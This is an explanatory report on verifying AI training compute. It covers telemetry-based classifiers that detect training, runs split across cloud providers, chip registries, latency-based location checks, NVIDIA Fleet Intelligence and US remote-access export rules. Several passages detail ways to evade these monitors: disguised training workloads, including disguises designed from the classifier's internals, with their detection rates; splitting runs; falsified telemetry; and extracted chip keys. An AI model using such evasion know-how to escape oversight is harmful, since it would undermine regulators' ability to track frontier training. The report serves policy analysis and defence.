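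Wave tests two kinds of claim about a model's size. A claim that the model is at least a certain size matters to a customer who is paying for a large model and might get a small one. A claim that it is no larger than a certain size is closer to what a regulator would ask about. Wave checks either claim by looking for a model that would fit the readings but break the claim. The tests on minimum size used models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families, with claimed minimums of 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size. The 0.75 claim is true, so finding such a model is a false alarm, while the 1.25 claim is false, so failing to find one is a miss. The tests on maximum size also included programs restructured to evade the check.

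Collecting this detail slows a job considerably. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave reads 24 counters for each GPU program and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A job would therefore take 13 to 54 times as long, and even at the lower figure, 30 days of training would become more than a year. They attribute the slowdown to Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining individual GPU programs, which was not designed for continuous monitoring.

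A provider could cut the average slowdown to between 1.2% and 5.3% by profiling a sample of one thousandth of the work. However, the tenant would easily notice when part of its job ran 13 times slower, and might change what it does during those periods. Sampling would therefore work best with a tenant that has no reason to cheat.

Some readings fall between the two extremes. Rahman and Tajdari mention that NVIDIA's software for monitoring data centres can report how active the tensor cores are and how much data passes between GPUs. If the tensor cores were active for half the time, a meter with that reading could halve its 16-bit ceiling, apart from a small allowance for arithmetic done elsewhere on the chip. It would still need the number format to convert activity into FLOP.

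Even an exact count of FLOP and bytes would not show whether a program was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. They ran 286 configurations of non-training workloads, such as image classification and prompt processing, on an H100 NVL, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. A test based on any single ratio of this kind would therefore count a lot of ordinary inference as training.

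### Recognising training from ordinary telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier uses cheaper readings and looks at how they change over time. Once a second, it takes nine readings from NVML:

- GPU utilisation and memory utilisation
- the amount of device memory in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processing units and of the memory
- the data sent and received over the connection to the host

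Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the GPU, and they reveal nothing directly about the model's weights or data. But the host cannot collect them when the GPU is in passthrough.

To build the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idling. In 421 of the training runs, the program disguised what it was doing.

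The software cuts each recording into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features for each. Many are simple statistics, such as the average power draw or the spread of the memory readings. Others describe rhythm, such as how closely the power draw resembles its level ten seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and together the trees produce a probability that the GPU was training.

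Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs that they had not used to build it. They divided the runs into five groups, built a classifier from four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group because neighbouring windows overlap and look almost the same. If a run had been split between groups, the classifier could have scored well just by matching test windows to similar ones used to build it.

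But this test let the classifier learn from other runs of the same kinds of work, including the same disguises. For a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari grouped the disguises into 20 families and removed one family at a time from the training data. The disguises vary how hard the GPU works, reduce memory use, imitate other programs, mix training with inference, spread training over several GPUs, or exploit knowledge of the classifier.

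Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld all examples of a family of disguises, the average detection rate was still 92.2%, but it was below 90% for five families. They had designed two of these five after studying the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. The average detection rate was 87% for one and 43% for the other, the lowest of any family. The next lowest, 59%, was for one of the simplest disguises, which only kept the GPU's utilisation low.

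The 43% figure is for fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of an existing model and is heavily mixed with other work. This would be a serious weakness if a rule banned all training, but it is less worrying for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a developer could hardly reach that way. The disguises that spread training over several GPUs are closer to a large run, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of those even without examples. But Rahman and Tajdari tested them on machines with up to eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses thousands across many hosts.

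Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to keep the advantage because training uses more energy than inference. Training includes a backward pass, so processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much computing as in inference. But the meter does not measure how much text the GPU processed, and three times as much inference could use a similar amount of energy in total. A verifier can therefore use energy readings to detect training only if it also knows how much output to expect.

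Disguises can leave traces elsewhere on the machine. On a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with four of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. NVML doesn't measure this extra activity. An operating system kernel that already counts each tenant's processor time would record it, so a meter on the host has an advantage over one that reads only the GPU.

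### New chips and unfamiliar programs

A classifier built on one kind of GPU may fail on another because the chips differ in power draw, memory and clock speed. When Rahman and Tajdari built classifiers with data from one data-centre GPU model and tested them on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. But classifiers built on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

Training on data from several GPU models largely solves this. A classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU models correctly classified undisguised work on the ninth at least 99.4% of the time. A regulator could therefore probably use one classifier on a new NVIDIA chip without first collecting data from it. But many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the result is stronger evidence about new hardware than about new software. When a whole program was left out of training instead, accuracy on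 undisguised work averaged 97.6%.

The programs tested were less varied than those a provider's customers would run. They did not include inference servers that handle many users at once, which do much of the AI work in data centres, or large data-processing jobs. All the GPUs came from NVIDIA, so the results don't cover AMD's or Google's chips. The disguises used PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test an evader who writes custom GPU programs.

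Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful in 2024, judging it "likely difficult" to classify a chip's work from outside signs such as power consumption if the adversary was a state. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, since they could then collect correctly labelled examples from the operator's own machines. Rahman and Tajdari's results support this idea, because examples greatly improved detection. Classification could still be difficult against a state, which could prepare disguises that nobody has recorded and might also falsify the telemetry. Kimpson's later work on supply current avoids false telemetry but has difficulties with examples of permitted work.

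Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make classification less important. An operator could connect a group of, say, 128 chips closely to each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. This outside connection would be fast enough to deliver generated text but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. The arrangement would restrict what the chips can do, regardless of the telemetry. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

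### When most alarms are false

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2% accurate, but most of their runs were training. For a provider whose customers rarely train models, the false-positive rate, the share of other work that the classifier misclassifies as training, is more important. It was 3.06%, and the classifier detected 98.9% of real training in the same test.

Suppose that a provider checks 10,000 jobs and that both rates apply to whole jobs. If 1% of the jobs are training, the classifier correctly flags 99 of the 100 training jobs. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, which is 303 jobs. Only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are then right. In general, if a share b of the jobs are training, the share of alarms that are right is

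0.989b / (0.989b + 0.0306(1 − b))

| Share of jobs that are training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

A provider could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before the classifier raises an alarm, but the classifier would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider that doesn't want to trouble its customers.

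The published rate appears to apply to 30-second windows. A GPU that ran inference all day would fill 2,880 non-overlapping windows, and about 88 of them would look like training, so the provider should not investigate a customer because of one flagged window. If errors were random, a day's record would distinguish even the hardest-to-detect disguised training from honest inference, since 43% of the training windows would be flagged, compared with 3% of the inference windows. But errors probably cluster. One unusual but innocent program might look like training all day, and the 43% is an average over three variants of the disguise, some of which may be much harder to detect.

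A provider can avoid most of this trouble by checking the hours first, as Heim and colleagues recommended, and classifying work only for customers above the 16-bit limit of 2.8 million H100-hours. If that leaves 20 customers, a 3% false-positive rate per customer would produce less than one false alarm on average.

For those customers, the classifier can also lower the ceiling. Over a year, 1,024 H100s provide 9.0 million GPU-hours. To show that it stayed below 10^25 FLOP, the customer has to show that at least 69% of those hours went to something other than training. False positives matter little here, because the wrongly flagged hours stay in the training total. If the customer did no training, the wrongly flagged hours would total about 270,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of the 2.8 million allowed.

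Missed training is more dangerous, since the verifier would wrongly subtract those hours. But the ceiling leaves some margin for missed hours, because it assumes that every remaining hour ran at full speed. Suppose a customer trains at 40% of peak speed and disguises the work so that the classifier recognises only 43% of it. By the time the customer reaches 10^25 FLOP, it has used 7.0 million GPU-hours. The classifier has flagged 3.0 million of them, which is still above the limit of 2.8 million, so the customer could not prove compliance. At 50% of peak, the same disguise would succeed. In general, the verifier won't clear a run of this size by mistake as long as the share of training the classifier detects is higher than the fraction of peak speed the training achieves.

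## Machines that no meter covers

A ceiling on a customer's training compute is valid only if it covers every machine the customer used. A provider can add up the records from all its own hosts, but not its competitors' records. A developer that rents from several providers could therefore train a model with compute above a threshold while each provider correctly reports an amount well below the threshold.

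### One training run at four providers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% more than the EU's threshold, and splits the work equally among four providers. Each provider's machines perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the illustrative rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU, that takes about 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about 2,900 GPUs for 30 days.

If the GPUs are H100s, each provider supplied less than the minimum of 2.8 million GPU-hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Each can therefore correctly rule out that the customer crossed the threshold on its machines. But the four together supplied 8.3 million GPU-hours, about three times that minimum. The threshold applies to the model, so the developer still has its legal duties after splitting the run, but no single provider has evidence that those duties apply.

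The developer could use the providers one after another, copying the model from each to the next. This needs no special technique, because developers save a run's state at intervals anyway. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in less than 15 minutes. The complete state of a training run is several times larger, but copying it still takes hours at most, while training takes weeks.

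Using all four providers at once is harder. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their results. Connections between data centres are rarely fast enough to do this at every training step, as is usual, so researchers are developing methods that exchange less data. Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. At the illustrative rate, 5,000 chips perform 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so two such sites could together cross the EU's threshold in that time.

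Developers have little reason to accept the inconvenience of splitting a training run across many sites while large runs are legal. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres unless an agreement prohibits them. Under such an agreement, they expect that anyone who broke it would probably spread the work widely. Today's training runs are therefore a poor guide to how often developers would split them under a ban.

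### Putting the records back together

A run split across four providers leaves records at all four, and a regulator that combines those records can detect the split. Banks have the same problem with customers who divide a cash deposit to stay below a reporting limit.

A developer could rent through four subsidiaries, so providers need to find out who ultimately owns each customer so that the regulator knows the four are one. American export rules already expect something similar of companies that ship advanced chips to foreign data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these exporters should keep records of whether a data centre's customers have direct or indirect owners in China or certain other countries. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve this warning sign before shipping.

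The providers also have to report customers who are far below the threshold. If they report everyone above 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs more than ten providers to reach 10^25 without appearing in the shared record. Lowering the limit to 10^23 raises that number to more than a hundred, and each provider adds cost and more people who might notice. But a lower limit also covers many more ordinary customers, since 390 H100s at peak speed take a month to perform 10^24 FLOP, while only 39 can perform 10^23 in the same time.

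A high combined total still doesn't prove that a customer trained a model above the threshold. A company that used 8.3 million GPU-hours to run a chatbot would have the same total as the developer in the example, so the regulator would need a workload classifier or some other evidence that the GPUs were training. Even then, the customer may have trained four separate models with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the threshold. To distinguish this from training one large model, the regulator has to ask which model each job was training and check the answer, for example against saved weights. Large transfers between the providers would also suggest a single model. Barnett suggests that internet service providers could look for traffic typical of distributed training, but thinks a competent adversary might be able to hide it.

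Splitting a run is probably a poor way to hide it if the company rents from established providers in cooperating countries. The company would leave four sets of contracts and invoices and have to hide its ownership of all four accounts from people with a duty to check. Its staff would also know, and Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews, which don't depend on a meter, likely to be effective. Splitting is much more promising for a developer that can use its own machines or providers outside the reporting system.

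Better algorithms could eventually make splitting unnecessary. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a developer could match the example's model a year later with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It could do that at a single provider without reaching the threshold.

### Finding clusters that report nothing

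Combining records doesn't help a regulator find a data centre that keeps none. The regulator can instead use a chip registry, which records each accelerator when it leaves the factory and then tracks its owner and location. The regulator compares the registry with the meters' reports. If the registry lists 100,000 chips in a country and the meters cover 92,000, then 8,000 are unaccounted for. At the illustrative rate, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in 36 days.

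Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because such centres may be hard to detect and distributed training makes each building less important. Barnett says that tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and some governments will not want inspectors to count the chips in their military data centres.

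The share of chips that a registry covers can be misleading, because a developer needs only a certain number. A registry that included 99% of ten million chips would still miss 100,000. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as saying that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The 10,000 GPUs in a single shipment of that size could cross the EU's threshold in about a month.

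A registry also goes out of date when somebody moves the chips. Location checks can reveal this without a visit. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a signature that proves its identity. The server measures the time t between sending the message and receiving the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

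d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose that a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a server there gets an answer after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Guangzhou in southern China, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. The operator can delay the answer and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point, as Scher and Thiergart explain, is the chip's private key. Anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was somewhere else.

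The method seems cheap. Transformer reports that Grunewald's institute estimates the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s using ordinary cloud servers.

Inspectors can also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart point out that this could begin immediately, whereas location checks that can withstand attacks by a state would probably need better-protected chips. But inspectors need permission to enter, and they can only visit sites they know about.

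None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. Like a provider's billing records, a registry shows possession but not use, and it does not identify the user. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that location tracking does not identify the user either, since a company can use chips in another country without importing any hardware.

A registry of who owns which chips is enough to clear only small owners. About 320 H100s running at their dense 16-bit peak could reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in one year, so an owner with fewer could not have crossed it in that time using 16-bit arithmetic. For owners with more, the regulator also needs a meter.

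### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data centres, is the closest thing in use to a shared record of GPUs. NVIDIA originally intended it for maintenance, such as finding GPUs that overheat or fail. The company presented it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available in May 2026.

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each host. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The documentation that NVIDIA (2026) publishes with the agent's source code lists what it reads:

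- each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and error messages
- the host's use of its processor, memory, disks and network
- details of the driver, CUDA, containers and network connections between hosts

The agent uses less than 1% of the host's processor time. Its code is open source, so customers can check what it collects, and they can also have it write the readings to a local file. The agent is read-only and cannot slow a job, refuse a tenant a GPU or change any settings, so Fleet Intelligence cannot cap the use it observes.

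The service can also attest GPUs. Once a day or on request, an NVIDIA server checks signed measurements from each GPU. NVIDIA supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence monitors older Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. Hopper hardware could probably support attestation, since the demonstration of location checks relied on the H100's ability to prove its identity.

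On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. Fleet Intelligence is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their GPUs during US Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the company would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were where they should be.

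TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA's announcement named no penalty for companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid found no starting date and no description of how the audits would establish location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses server readings and communication delays. The method matters because the locations on the customer's dashboard are not measured. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that a newly enrolled host has no location group until the customer assigns it to one. A delay measured by a trusted server would be much better evidence of location.

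The customer also enrols each host, so any host it leaves out doesn't appear. To notice the omission, an auditor has to compare the enrolled GPUs with sales records. Fleet Intelligence can supply the list of enrolled GPUs, but it cannot find a hidden cluster without the sales records.

Fleet Intelligence is organised around machines and locations rather than models, and it does not count FLOP, so it is not a compute meter for training rules. Its readings also pass through a host that the operator controls, even when the GPU is attested.

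NVIDIA's service could still be a useful part of a meter. It keeps data for 365 days by default, long enough to calculate how many hours an honest operator's GPUs were busy over a year. The agent also collects most of the kinds of readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. But coverage is far from complete. The November requirement leaves out American cloud companies, and the service doesn't cover other manufacturers' chips. At the illustrative rate, the 100,000 GPUs NVIDIA mentioned could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. NVIDIA's cloud alone has several hundred thousand GPUs.

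### American rules on chips and remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access two weeks before NVIDIA's announcement. BIS (2026) said the rule should prevent companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

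The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain foreign companies a large amount of computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, as *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) also reports.

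The rule limits capacity, so a customer with access to 750 H100s is at the limit whether it uses them or not. It would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at the illustrative rate. A provider can comply using its records of which customer has which GPUs, without measuring what they do. But chips already installed in a data centre can require a new licence if the data centre starts giving a covered company access above the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had described restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing the accumulation and use of computing over time.

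The rule partly addresses splitting by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing one network among several buildings. The rule is less clear about a customer who rents 600 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. Each provider is below the limit at 9.5 million TPP, but the customer has 2,400 chips in total. If the customer linked them for distributed training, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked data centers, but the providers might not know about the link.

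Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to require data centres there to declare their GPU imports and power use. These declarations would give the Malaysian government a record of who has the chips and a rough outside measure of how much they are used.

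The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The House of Representatives has passed this act, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. NVIDIA says it supports giving the November rule a basis in statute.

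The Chip Security Act deals with the location of chips. On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions on remote access. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

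The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original 2025 bill. One permitted mechanism is a "periodic" inspection at the customer's site. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator that knows the date can move evidence beforehand. The objection is sound, although the bill's wording would also let the department make the visits unpredictable.

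A chip could satisfy either the Chip Security Act or the November rule without anyone counting its operations. Both would help a regulator find machines and identify their users, but the regulator would need other evidence to establish how much training took place.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

NVIDIA has long argued against building remote controls into its chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company objected to kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and back doors, which give someone hidden access to it. NVIDIA said these would give hackers a way in, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

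Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can answer a message with its signed identity without letting the sender stop it or read its data. This reply is strong for reporting but much weaker for capping, because under offline licensing a regulator can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. That is close to what NVIDIA means by a kill switch, even if nothing about it is secret.

Foreign customers may distrust monitored chips even if the mechanism is harmless. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the pending bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same for AI chips and says Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. If he is right, strict rules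 could also make a registry less complete, because chips made outside the American supply chain would be harder for the United States to track.

A September 2025 Transformer article described Chinese chips as still far behind in quality and scale, so customers who left NVIDIA would have given up a lot. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection has become harder to defend since NVIDIA decided to require its own customers to use a location tool, although covering every exported chip would be a much larger undertaking.

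Privacy depends on what the operator has to report. A delay measurement gives only a maximum distance from a server and reveals nothing about the customer's work. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than it needs to locate a chip. Power, memory and utilisation readings can reveal when a company is training a model, which it may not want its supplier to know. An open-source agent lets the company see what data is sent, but that does little to protect its privacy if it has to send the data to do business. The requirement could limit reports to identity and location.

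The arrangement also gives NVIDIA considerable power, because the company sells the chips, decides which providers must accept monitoring, runs the server that checks the GPUs and receives the readings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Buyers have little room to refuse. An executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new export rules add another layer of compliance for honest, already vetted customers, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for GPUs.

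The practical case for relying on NVIDIA is that it already knows its customers and can act before a law takes effect, while BIS has few staff and a worldwide market to police. A government that did not want to depend on NVIDIA could collect the readings itself, because the agent can send them to any server that accepts a common open format. Foreign providers would then report directly to a government, possibly not their own, which some might find harder to accept than reporting to NVIDIA.
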